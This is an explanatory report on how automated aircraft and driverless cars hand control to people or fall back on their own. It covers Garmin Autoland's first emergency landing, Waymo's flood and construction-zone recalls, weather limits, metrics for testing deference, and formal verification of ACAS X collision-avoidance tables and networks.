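- The autopilot has had to level the aircraft after unstable flying, and has stayed in that mode for a long time.

After an automatic trigger, the pilot has about two minutes to cancel before Autoland takes control. After a button press, Autoland takes control within ten seconds. The pilot can also disconnect it at any point in the flight.

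Once in control, Autoland sets the transponder to the emergency code 7700 and broadcasts its planned actions by radio. It searches within 200 nautical miles for a suitable airport, based on weather, terrain, fuel and runway length. Unless terrain or an obstacle is close, it flies straight and level for 25 seconds before turning towards the airport. It then lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. It cannot abandon a landing and climb away for another attempt, a manoeuvre called a go-around.

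Other manufacturers use different responses. After a loss of cabin pressure in an Airbus A350, the crew has 15 seconds to react to an alert before the autopilot starts a rapid descent. If the aircraft was following its planned route, it moves about three nautical miles to the right. Some Dassault jets turn 90 degrees left instead. IFATCA wants international standards for these systems because controllers have to clear traffic from a path they did not choose and may not be able to predict.

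#### A lower standard for emergencies

Automatic landing systems on airliners have two or three copies of critical equipment because airlines routinely use these systems in fog. Aviation regulators generally expect no more than one catastrophic failure of such equipment per billion flight hours. Garmin argued that this standard would make Autoland too expensive for small aircraft, and regulators relaxed some of their requirements.

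The safety case for an automatic landing depends on what would happen without it. As an invented example, if an aircraft with an unconscious pilot has a 95% chance of crashing, an automatic landing that fails one time in 100 cuts the risk to 1%. If a healthy pilot would crash only once in 100,000 landings, using the same system would make a crash 1,000 times more likely. The FAA-approved flight manual supplement for the King Air B200 therefore limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The FAA told The Air Current that this includes partial incapacitation.

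### The first emergency landing

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. It was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*, the pilots put on their oxygen masks immediately. The emergency descent system and Autoland activated automatically, and the pilots left them on.

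Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. It broadcast "pilot incapacitation", the runway and the expected time to landing, which was 19 minutes in one message. The tower controller told another pilot that the King Air had no radio, closed the airport to other traffic and cleared the aircraft to land on any runway. The King Air landed safely in Autoland's first emergency use.

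The pilots were conscious throughout, and a nearby pilot heard one of them report on the emergency frequency that they had lost pressure. The Air Current describes a recording in which one of the King Air's pilots says they can talk only on that frequency. Another voice adds that they would have to cancel Autoland to change it. Garmin had designed the controls mainly for passengers, so it had given less thought to what a conscious pilot might want to do.

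### Were the pilots right to leave it on?

The aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, defended the decision. The pilots were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The system was "all-or-nothing", so they could not keep its navigation while using the radio normally. The company cited the captain's emergency authority under section 91.3 and said the pilots were ready to take over if anything went wrong.

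Pilots have a good medical reason to leave such a system on, because lack of oxygen impairs judgement, often before the person notices, and a mask can leak or fail. A pilot who cancels Autoland because they feel well may be unable to restart it a few minutes later. If they leave it on, they can watch it and disconnect it while they remain alert, so either the pilot or the system can land the aircraft.

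The case against relying on Autoland here is that regulators approved it for people with no better option. These pilots could have flown the aircraft themselves, so the emergency may not have required them to go beyond the flight manual's limits. A reader commenting on Ryan's article, *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, argued that the pilots could have turned towards lower ground to the west and descended sooner, and said that Autoland instead crossed the mountains at 18,000 feet for about ten minutes without cabin pressure. That would have been very dangerous if the pilots' masks had failed, though descending through icy cloud near mountains also has serious risks.

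Leaving Autoland on at first seems easier to justify than leaving it on all the way to the runway. In the first minutes, the pilots had to find out whether their oxygen was working and whether the aircraft was damaged. Once they were lower and thinking clearly, their own flying was probably more dependable than it had been, and they could have explained the situation to controllers. But taking over near the ground is also risky, particularly for pilots who have spent the flight watching rather than flying.

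Pilots supervising Autoland also need to know that it cannot go around, but these pilots may not have known, because the flight manual supplement does not mention it. If a vehicle had moved onto the runway, a pilot who expected Autoland to climb away might have waited too long to disconnect it. The safe landing does not settle whether the decision was right, because one success is little evidence of how often a system fails. The FAA opened an investigation into the event.

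### What silence should mean

When a person does not respond, a system can continue as before or switch to a fallback. The King Air's pilots intentionally let Autoland continue, but the automatic radio messages described their inaction as incapacitation.

The probability that a silent pilot is incapacitated depends on what has just happened. Suppose an alert pilot misses 1% of prompts and an unconscious pilot misses all of them. In ordinary cruise, if one pilot in 100,000 is unconscious, a missed prompt raises the probability of unconsciousness to only about 0.1%. After a loss of cabin pressure, if that probability was already 10%, one missed prompt raises it to about 92%. A short response deadline therefore makes sense after a pressure alarm, but would cause many needless takeovers by the automation in normal flight.

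Repeating the prompt helps. In ordinary cruise, three missed prompts in a row would raise the probability to about 91% if an alert pilot's misses are independent. They may not be, because a broken display could hide all three prompts. A second kind of prompt, such as a loud sound, guards against that.

Treating silence as consent to continue is reasonable when the current course is safe and other people can predict it. For example, under US rules, a pilot whose radio fails in cloud normally continues along the cleared route, and controllers keep other aircraft away from it. Treating silence as consent is dangerous when the situation is getting worse and the silent person may be unable to act, as on the Learjet. Automatic ground-collision avoidance therefore takes over from the pilot at the last moment when recovery is still possible.

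Stopping when nobody responds makes sense for a Level 3 car whose driver has ignored a transition demand for ten seconds, since the driver may be asleep. It is dangerous where stopping creates a new hazard, such as on a fast road without a shoulder, or where one failure prevents many people from responding at once. During the San Francisco blackout, cars waiting for remote staff added to the traffic jams, which made the cars hard to retrieve.

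The Cruise car moved again 0.05 seconds after stopping, which gave its remote staff no time to object, so their silence could not count as consent. If a car has stopped after a collision and receives no instruction, it should stay still at least until someone has checked the situation, unless it detects an immediate danger such as fire.

A system should also report accurately that nobody has responded. Autoland could have broadcast "no pilot response, automatic landing in progress", which would have been true whether the pilots were unconscious or watching. Controllers would still have cleared the runway but would have had more reason to keep trying to reach the crew.

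## Storms, floods and the limits of permitted operation

A fallback deals with a problem after it has begun. Operators can prevent some problems by keeping vehicles out of weather they cannot handle, which requires a limit and a way to tell when a vehicle has reached it.

### How engineers write a weather limit

Weather limits form part of the operational design domain. Engineers usually write them in terms of rain rate, visibility, wind or water depth.

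Rain rate, in millimetres per hour, is easy to measure. US forecasters call rain heavy above about 7.6 mm an hour. But the rate is a poor guide to flooding, which depends on where the water goes. If 25 mm falls in an hour and none drains away, the water is 25 mm deep on flat ground but 250 mm deep in a dip that collects the runoff from ten times its own area.

Visibility is the distance at which a person or sensor can make out an object. A car should be able to stop within that distance, so the limit depends on its speed v, its reaction time t and its braking rate a:

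stopping distance = v × t + v² / 2a

Suppose spray cuts the sensors' range to 60 metres, and the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared on the wet road. It can then travel at up to 72 km/h and still stop within that range. If the range falls to 30 metres, the maximum speed falls to 49 km/h. A car can therefore meet a visibility limit by slowing down, at least until it becomes a hazard to faster traffic.

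Aircraft wind limits usually apply to the crosswind, the part of the wind that blows across the runway. It equals the wind speed multiplied by the sine of the angle between the wind and the runway, so a 30-knot wind at 40 degrees gives a crosswind of about 19 knots. A gust can push the crosswind over the limit at touchdown even when the average crosswind is within it.

Water depth is the most important factor for a car in a flood. A 2,000 kg car with a flat, watertight underside of nine square metres, 15 cm above the road, floats in about 37 cm of water, because each centimetre the water rises above the underside supports about 90 kg. At 26 cm, the water supports half the car's weight, and the tyres have lost about half their grip. A current can push the car sideways well before it floats, which fits the US National Weather Service's warning that 12 inches (30 cm) of moving water can carry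 away most cars.

Depth is also the hardest of these quantities for a car to measure, so operators use substitutes such as rain rate, official alerts and maps of low-lying roads. These substitutes fail when the water comes from a source other than rain. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how its cars would respond to flooding from a burst water main and got no answer.

### How a system learns that it has reached a limit

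| Source of information | Typical notice | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Hours to days | Which streets will flood |
| Official alert | Minutes to hours, sometimes none | Floods that start before forecasters have evidence |
| Reports from other cars in the fleet | None for the first car, minutes for the rest | Streets that no car has visited |
| The car's own sensors | Seconds | Water depth, and anything out of view |

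A fleet needs several sources of warning because the earlier a warning comes, the less precise it is. Operators can keep cars in the depot because of a forecast, but they cannot tell from it which lane will flood. A car travelling at 40 mph that detects water 50 metres ahead has barely enough room to stop at the braking rate used above, and only if the software brakes immediately.

Weather limits also have to work differently before a trip and during it. Ending a ride early may leave the passenger on a wet street and the car in a traffic lane, whereas someone refused a ride can usually wait indoors. US airline rules make a similar distinction. A crew may not begin the final part of an instrument approach if the latest report puts visibility below the minimum. If they are already on it when the report arrives, they may continue down to the height at which they must decide whether to land,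 and may land if they can see the runway. They will soon see the actual conditions, and can still climb away if they can't land.

The limit for starting a trip should therefore be stricter, and the operator has to apply it early. If the longest ride takes 40 minutes and cars need another 30 to reach the depot, the operator must stop accepting rides 70 minutes before it expects conditions to cross the limit. A flash flood alert that gives 20 minutes' notice comes too late for that. The operator also needs somewhere to send cars already on the road, preferably parking places on high ground chosen in advance.

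### San Antonio: the car detected the water and drove in

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Claims Journal reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas, and that the flood swept the car into a creek.

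The car detected the flood, but its software then responded wrongly. Slowing down is sensible when it gives the sensors time to improve an estimate, such as whether a dark patch is water or new tarmac. But it does not reveal how deep the water is, so the car had little more reason to enter when it reached the edge than when it first detected the flood. Under the invented costs used earlier for a flooded dip, it should have stopped without asking anyone once the chance of impassable water exceeded about 6%.

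The filing limits the defect to "higher speed roadways", where a car "may slow but not stop", and gives no cause. Engineers may have made the software less likely to stop on faster roads because a stationary car there is more likely to be hit from behind. That concern is reasonable, but a car can pull over or turn round before it reaches the water, and being hit from behind is not obviously worse than driving into a flooded creek.

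Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. All of them already had the new restrictions, which Waymo described as an interim remedy.

These restrictions reduced the number of floods that cars would meet but did not change how the software would respond to one. NHTSA described the final remedy as "currently under development" in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), and required Waymo to file an amended report describing it. The recall documents from May contain no final remedy, and Waymo was still working on software updates after the next flood later that month.

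### Atlanta: the flood came before the alert

A storm flooded streets in Atlanta on 20 May, before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood advisory. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the storm was rapid and had not been predicted, and that official alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring. An empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and had to be recovered, while "a handful" of others were held up for a time. Waymo suspended its Atlanta service, as it had in San Antonio in late April.

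Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was riding in one of the other cars. Her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours, and she described three separate problems:

1. The car tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park. An agent had to reverse it out.
2. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked to a halt and stayed there for five to ten minutes before getting out by itself.
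3. Under a bridge, it chose the right-hand lane and got stuck, although the water was shallower in the left-hand lane and other cars were getting through there. An agent reversed it again.

The late alert explains why the cars were on the road, but not why these three events happened. The car drove into the second car-length of water at normal speed, which suggests that detection also failed, unlike in San Antonio. In the first event, the fallback made matters worse. Engineers usually build roads slightly higher in the middle so that rain drains to the sides, and a car that pulls over during a flood may move into deeper water.

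Knudsen's account also seems to conflict with Waymo's statement three months earlier that it had never used remote driving. But the agent may only have suggested a path backwards, which the car then followed, and a passenger would find it hard to tell that from remote driving.

A fleet operator need not wait for a government alert, because its own cars can detect flooding. Suppose 100 cars are driving in a storm and each meets a flooded road once every five hours on average. The fleet would then meet one every three minutes. If the operator waited half an hour for an alert, its cars would have about ten encounters. If it acted within five minutes of the first encounter, they would have only one or two more. A burst water main could cause a single report, so reports from two separate low points would be better evidence of a storm. The operator could close the affected streets after the first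 report and consider a wider pause after the second.

### San Francisco: the pause came after cars were stuck

On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its robotaxi service across San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay because of a storm, notifying riders through the app shortly after 11 a.m. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reports that the company had tracked the storm for hours and reduced its operations before the full pause.

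*Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a car had already stopped in front of water spouting from manholes at about 10:20 a.m., blocking one of the street's few passable lanes. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a register of robot incidents, lists a second disabled car at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. At about the same time, a passenger, Edward Frazer, posted that he had been in a Waymo for an hour and a half, that it had pulled over more than ten times, and that he could no longer reach the company's support staff. He guessed that too many people were calling. If so, this repeated a problem from the blackout of the previous December.

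The car on Oak Street stopped before the water, as the San Antonio car should have. This was cautious, but the street had few usable lanes left, so the car blocked everyone behind it. An operator deciding whether to keep a fleet running has to count these blockages as well as flooded cars.

The car might also have learned more from the traffic. Suppose it estimates a 20% chance that the lane ahead is impassable, and that 99% of vehicles get across a passable lane and 30% get across an impassable one. After the car watches one similar vehicle cross, its estimate should fall to 7%, and after two, to about 2%. Under the costs used for the flooded dip, it should stop without asking at 7% and ask a person at 2%. After five crossings the estimate is below 0.1%, and the car should drive on. This works only if the other vehicles are no taller than the car and the water is not rising. Human drivers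 also misjudge floods. At about 10:35 that morning, firefighters rescued two people whose cars were stranded in floodwater.

Waymo's April restrictions may not have helped much, because their stated aim was to avoid flooding on faster roads and these cars were on city streets. The larger weakness was the timing of the pause. Waymo had reduced its fleet because of forecasts, but about 40 minutes passed between the Oak Street blockage and the notice in the app. If Frazer's account is right, his car had been encountering flooded streets for much longer. A rule could require a car to end its trip at the nearest safe place after, say, a third pull-over for water, and to alert managers that the area was flooding.

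### 23 November: stopping before the storm

Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service in advance, from 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, because of "severe atmospheric river forecasts, historic King Tides, and public safety advisories", as quoted in ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). An atmospheric river is a long band of moist air that can bring days of heavy rain. King tides are the highest tides of the year and can flood low streets near the sea even without rain.

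Waymo called the decision to pause service proactive. Mayor Daniel Lurie said that the company "has agreed" to pause, according to *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026). Both accounts can be true, but it is unclear from them who would decide next time. A limit that depends on the company's goodwill gives a city less assurance than one written into a permit. Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, reported that the pause would continue indefinitely.

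#### What an early pause costs

The cost rule for thresholds takes a simpler form here, because the operator pays the cost of pausing, C, whether or not the storm arrives. If L is the loss from a damaging storm that arrives while cars are running, and q is the chance of such a storm, pausing is cheaper when:

q > C / L

In a hypothetical example, pausing service for a day costs riders and the company $150,000, while a storm that hits with cars on the road costs $1 million in damage, recovery and blocked streets. The operator should pause when the chance of such a storm exceeds 15%. A city might give much more weight to delayed ambulances and put the loss at $3 million, which lowers the threshold to 5%. The city also doesn't lose the fares, so it has reason to want a pause at a lower chance of a storm than the company does.

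A pause was less disruptive than usual on 23 November because officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. But it fell in the week of Thanksgiving, and some riders cannot drive or have no car. Other riders would have travelled with a human driver instead. If they all did, the pause would remove the risk of stranded driverless cars but leave nearly as many vehicles on the flooded streets, some driven by people who overestimate how much water their cars can cross.

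The same approach would work poorly in Atlanta, which has thunderstorms on roughly 50 days a year. If only one of those days brings serious street flooding, the chance on any stormy day is 2%, far below the 15% threshold, and 49 of every 50 pauses would be needless. Forecasters can often predict an atmospheric river days ahead, but they may have less than an hour's notice of where a summer storm will drop its rain. A city with sudden storms therefore needs quicker reports from the fleet and vehicles that respond better when they reach floodwater.

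An operator could also pause service only in places known to flood, closing them at the first sign of heavy rain while still serving the hills. One such place is the part of the Mission District around Harrison Street, which Barmann calls notoriously flood-prone and where water reached about three feet on 18 November. Closing only these places would not have covered every street at risk, because water can also come up through the drains on streets not known to flood.

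### Construction zones: a limit the car could not recognise

Waymo's cars also crossed a limit unrelated to weather by entering construction zones. Six times between 11 and 19 April 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a planned freeway construction zone. The company restricted freeway driving, made changes and resumed. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

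NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 2 July, covers 3,871 fifth-generation systems. It gives two possible reasons for the errors: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. These faults need different repairs, because a rule against entering construction zones has no effect if the software never recognises one. If the software recognises the zone but treats a slow lorry in the next lane as the greater danger, the rule applies but carries too little weight.

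The recall software addressed both. It also slowed the car when it detected a possible construction zone, in effect acting at a lower probability. Waymo separately improved its information about planned closures and made more remote assistance available for cars that entered them. Closure information helps because road authorities know where planned works will be, so the car does not have to rely on cones alone. But schedules can be wrong, and they don't include lanes that crews close in emergencies.

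Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and all the affected cars had the new software by 29 June. On 30 July, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that freeway service in the Bay Area would resume within days.

In early November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Separately, on Interstate 280, a car appeared to try to get past Highway Patrol officers holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department judged the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the incursions had recurred after the corrective actions that followed May's incidents.

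Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also limited freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated performance. The lack of injuries is weak evidence of safety, since a few incursions would often end without harm even if each put road workers in serious danger. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

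The ban kept the cars off freeways altogether, rather than only out of construction zones. The cars could not reliably recognise a construction zone, but their maps show which roads are freeways. Waymo's interim flood remedy similarly excluded certain roads in certain weather, because the software could not be trusted to stop at the water. Broad limits like these prevent many safe trips as well as dangerous ones, so they are easiest to justify as temporary measures until the operator has tested a better response.

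### Thunderstorms: what airline pilots do

An operator setting a bad-weather threshold might use the decisions of experienced people as a guide. Airline pilots regularly choose whether to fly through a thunderstorm or around it, and radar records their choices.

Storms can contain severe turbulence, hail, lightning and downdraughts strong enough to force a landing aircraft into the ground. Weather radar mainly measures rain and hail, which are only a rough guide to turbulence. The FAA advises pilots to stay at least 20 miles from a storm that is severe or produces an intense radar echo. Keeping that distance may leave no route into a busy airport, so crews and controllers have to use their judgement.

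In *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft in the Terminal Area*, Rhoda and Pawlak (1999), of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, compared weather radar with the tracks of aircraft arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth in 1997. In nearly 2,000 encounters with storm cells, pilots flew through the cells about two-thirds of the time. They were more likely to do so when they were close to the airport, flying in the dark, following another aircraft or running late.

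Some of this is defensible. A pilot near the runway has little room to turn and will soon be on the ground. An aircraft that has just come through safely also provides evidence about the storm, like the cars crossing a flooded street. However, a storm can change within a couple of minutes. On 2 August 1985, a Learjet landed safely at Dallas-Fort Worth after flying through a storm near the runway. Delta flight 191, next in line, met a violent downdraught in the same storm and crashed, killing more than 130 people. If each crew relies on the one ahead, a long series of safe landings may reflect very little independent judgement.

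A storm is equally dangerous whether or not a journey is running late. Lateness only makes a detour more inconvenient, and few passengers would accept much additional risk of an accident to save 15 minutes.

#### Predicting when pilots will turn aside

Lincoln Laboratory later built models of pilots' behaviour at cruising altitude. DeLaura and Evans (2006) described an early version in *An Exploratory Study of Modeling Enroute Pilot Convective Storm Flight Deviation Behavior*, and the work became the Convective Weather Avoidance Model. The method has four main steps:

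1. Compare each flight's planned route with the path it flew, and find where the planned route crossed a storm.
2. Label the encounter a deviation if the aircraft went around, and a penetration if it stayed on course.
3. Measure the storm along the planned route, including the intensity of the rain and the height of the storm's top as seen on radar.
4. Find the combination of measurements that best separates deviations from penetrations.

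The storm's height relative to the aircraft was especially important, because a crew can often fly over a storm that looks intense on a flat radar map. The model gives a probability of deviation for each place, altitude and time. Traffic managers can use it to estimate which routes a storm will close.

The labels contain errors. An aircraft may leave its planned route because a controller offered a shortcut, so the model's builders had to separate such cases from detours around weather. Pilots also differ in the detours they choose, as crews in the same area did on the night that Air France flight 447 crashed.

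#### Should an automated aircraft copy them?

Pilots' behaviour is the right thing to model when predicting traffic. If most crews will avoid an area, controllers need to plan for that, whether or not the crews are right to avoid it.

The rule for setting safety thresholds requires the probability of injury or damage on each path, which the model does not give. If it predicts a 70% chance of deviation, about seven crews in ten would fly around the storm, but this doesn't show whether the other three would come to harm. An automated aircraft that deviated whenever the figure passed 50% would copy what most crews do, including any habit of pressing on at night or when late.

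Pilots' decisions are still a reasonable starting point for automated aircraft. Pilots use information that ground radar lacks, such as the look of the cloud, how rough the flight has been and reports from other crews. Their choices also come from a system with very few accidents, so developers would need a convincing reason to let an automated aircraft depart widely from them. Controllers and nearby crews can plan more easily around an aircraft that behaves as they expect.

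But a low accident rate can hide poor decisions, because most flights through storms end safely. Even if 1,300 storm penetrations produced no accidents, the true accident rate could, at the usual 95% confidence level, be as high as about one in 430, which no airline would accept. On 1 June 1999, American Airlines flight 1420 landed at Little Rock, Arkansas, as a thunderstorm reached the airport. The aircraft ran off the runway and broke apart, killing eleven people. The NTSB found that the crew should have abandoned the approach, and that they had continued even though the crosswind exceeded the airline's limit. An automated system that had learned from crews under similar pressure might also have landed despite the limit.

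Engineers could instead set a threshold by training a model on how rough storms were, as well as on whether pilots avoided them. Many airliners already measure turbulence from their own motion and report it automatically. But pilots avoid the worst storms, so there is the least data where a mistake would do the most harm. An automated aircraft would have to stay out of any storm that no pilot enters, relying on pilots' caution where it has no measurements.

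Human behaviour is a much weaker guide for cars in floods. US health authorities attribute more than half of flood drownings to people driving into dangerous water. Few drivers have crossed enough floods to learn what depth is dangerous, and those who got through may have wrongly concluded that driving through floodwater is safe.

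## Testing whether a system defers when it should

According to Alves and colleagues, aviation safety assurance currently relies on automation handing authority to a person when a safety problem arises. This is justified only if the handover happens when it should, leaves the person enough time, and leads to a good decision. "Defers properly" is too vague to test, so engineers have to replace it with claims about rates and times that a trial could disprove.

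### Measures of deference

The examples in this table are invented results for a car that encounters water on 5,200 roads, 200 of them impassable.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed deferral rate | Missed deferrals ÷ cases in which the system should have deferred | Drove into 4 of 200 impassable roads: 2% |
| Needless deferral rate | Needless deferrals ÷ cases the system could have handled as well alone | Asked about 250 of 5,000 passable roads: 5% |
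| Time margin | Time left when deference begins − time the person needs | 12 seconds to the water − 20 seconds for an answer: 8 seconds short |
| Response success | Correct answers in time ÷ requests | 424 of 446: 95% |
| Fallback success | Safe outcomes ÷ cases in which the person failed | 21 of 22: 95% |

The choice of denominator can make the same results look good or bad. This car asked needlessly on 5% of passable roads, but 56% of its requests were needless. A company should publish the counts so that others can calculate both rates.

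Missed deferrals are the hardest to count because the car's log doesn't record them. Testers need a separate record of road conditions, such as water depth readings from a gauge or a person's review of the video. They also have to judge the car by the information available to it at the time. A car that drives into water of unknown depth has missed a deferral even if the water turns out to be shallow.

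As with drivers taking back control, the time a car waits for a person to answer should be based on slow responses. If the average answer takes ten seconds but one in 20 takes more than 40, a car that waits 15 seconds will often switch to its fallback before the answer arrives.

Testers also need to check what the vehicle does in each case. Waymo's car in San Antonio would have passed a test of detection alone, because it detected the floodwater before driving into it.

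### How failures combine

Suppose a car's sensor misses dangerous water 1% of the time. When it detects the water, the car asks a person, who fails to give a usable answer 5% of the time. The car then uses a fallback, which fails 2% of the time. The whole arrangement fails if detection fails, or if the person and the fallback both fail:

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.05 × 0.02) = 0.011, or about 1.1%

Missed detections cause 91% of these failures, because a car that has not detected the water neither sends a question to the staff nor starts a fallback. Eliminating all staff mistakes would reduce the total only to 1.0%, while halving the missed detections would reduce it to 0.6%.

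This calculation assumes that the fallback works equally well whether the person gives no answer or a wrong one, but many fallbacks start only when nobody answers. If two of the five percentage points are cases where the person wrongly answers "go", which the fallback does not catch, the total rises to 3.0%, and wrong answers cause about two-thirds of it.

#### When rain weakens everything at once

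Engineers might reduce detection failures by adding a monitor that stops the car when the sensor's view is too poor. If the sensor fails 1% of the time and the monitor 5%, multiplying the two rates gives a 0.05% chance that both fail at once. This is correct only if the failures are independent, which they may not be, because rain can cause both.

In this invented example, one encounter in ten happens in heavy rain.

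| Failure | Ordinary weather | Heavy rain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor misses the water | 0.1% | 9% | 1% |
| Monitor misses the sensor's failure | 1% | 40% | 5% |
| Person gives no usable answer | 2% | 32% | 5% |
| Fallback fails | 1% | 11% | 2% |
| Whole arrangement fails | 0.02% | 7.0% | 0.72% |

An engineer who combined the averages for the four parts would predict a total failure rate of 0.15%. The true average is nearly five times higher. About 97% of failures happen in heavy rain, when the rate is almost 50 times higher than predicted. The person does worse then because the rain also blurs the picture, and the fallback does worse because the roadside may be flooded.

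Engineers therefore need to test the parts together in the same conditions and count how often they fail together. A second source of information helps most if it fails for different reasons from the first, as a water gauge beside the road would. The F-16 that lost electrical power over South Korea had no such independent protection.

### Proving that collision advice is safe

Testing covers only the cases that somebody runs, whereas formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a property holds in every case a model covers. Researchers have applied formal verification extensively to ACAS X, which selects advisories from a precomputed table of scores. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that a wrong advisory could direct a pilot towards the other aircraft.

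The ACAS X table has about 29 million regions between its stored points, too many for the usual proof methods to handle directly. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked out where each advisory would be safe, then compared those regions with the table. They defined a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the method has four steps:

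1. Calculate the lowest path the aircraft can take while complying.
2. Surround the aircraft with a flat cylinder, 500 feet in radius and extending 100 feet above and below it.
3. Trace the space that the cylinder sweeps through as the aircraft moves relative to the other one.
4. Count the other aircraft as safe if it stays below or to the side of that space.

No position above the path is safe, because the pilot may climb faster than the minimum.

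While the aircraft accelerates upwards, its height gain after t seconds is:

v₀t + ½at²

Here v₀ is the aircraft's initial vertical speed and a is its vertical acceleration, which the design assumes to be at least a quarter of g for this advisory. An aircraft starting from level flight reaches 1,500 feet per minute after about 3.1 seconds and has climbed 100 feet after about 5.6. If another aircraft is approaching head-on at the same altitude, with a closing speed of 800 feet per second, the advisory must come while the two are at least 4,900 feet apart. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, the minimum distance is about 8,900 feet. The proof for delayed responses is even stricter because it allows for a pilot who first accelerates the wrong way.

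Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm that an advisory meeting their conditions prevents a near mid-air collision in the model. They then examined 4,461,600 head-on situations in the July 2014 version of the ACAS X table. In 44,306 of them, about 1%, the first advisory fell outside the proved safe region. No advisory could have guaranteed safety in 11,524 of those cases, but a different advisory would have in the other 32,782.

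In one case, an aircraft was climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards another that was 600 feet higher, 4,000 feet away and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. Without an advisory, the climbing aircraft would have passed about 560 feet above the other 20 seconds later. The table's advisory was not to climb, and levelling off in response would have reduced that gap to about 30 feet.

Jeannin and colleagues gave the developers specific cases to examine. The developers had already found some of them in simulation and planned to fix those. The complete system might still have prevented a collision in these cases, because ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its first advisory.

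#### Checking neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, advises turns. Its table of advice needed more than two gigabytes of memory, so researchers built a prototype that replaced the table with 45 neural networks that need less than three megabytes. Developers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out wrong advice between the tested points.

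Each network contains 300 units that leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. An exact analysis might have to consider both possibilities for every unit, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that considers the two possibilities separately only when necessary. It searches for an input that would break a stated property, and if it shows that none exists, the property holds.

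The researchers checked ten properties. All 42 networks tested satisfied one of them, which was never to report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and meets certain conditions. Another check found an input for which a network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to correct this by retraining. A third property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers judged this acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. Some checks ran out of time, and one property took about four and a half days of computing across 41 networks.

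These properties each concern a single command from the network. An aircraft receives a new command every second and moves in between, so a series of individually reasonable turns could still lead to a collision. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from collisions one second at a time, checking which earlier positions and commands could have led to them. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid to make the number of cases finite. Where they could not prove the system safe, they made the grid finer until they found collisions that also occurred with the original networks.

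The three analyses rest on different assumptions about pilots and sensors.

| Analysis | Pilot or aircraft response | Sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Jeannin and colleagues | Complies within a set delay in the proof, and immediately in the comparison with ACAS X | Exact positions and speeds |
| Katz and colleagues | Not included | Inputs taken as correct, with separate checks on small changes |
| Bak and Tran | Follows every turn exactly and immediately | No errors |

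Real pilots often respond to advisories late or weakly, so a proof that assumes prompt compliance does not apply to many real encounters. Bak and Tran's result is different because they found collisions even under favourable assumptions, without the delays and sensor errors a real system would face. Both Jeannin and colleagues and Bak and Tran also assumed that the other aircraft flew straight. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, warn that severe restrictions of this kind limit the practical value of such guarantees.

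#### What newer tools can do

Verification tools have become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that included 186 checks of the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The original checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished.

But in the main part of the contest, at least eight of the 13 tools gave an incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample at least once. When a tool reports that a property is true, the organisers would eventually like it to produce a proof that another program can check.

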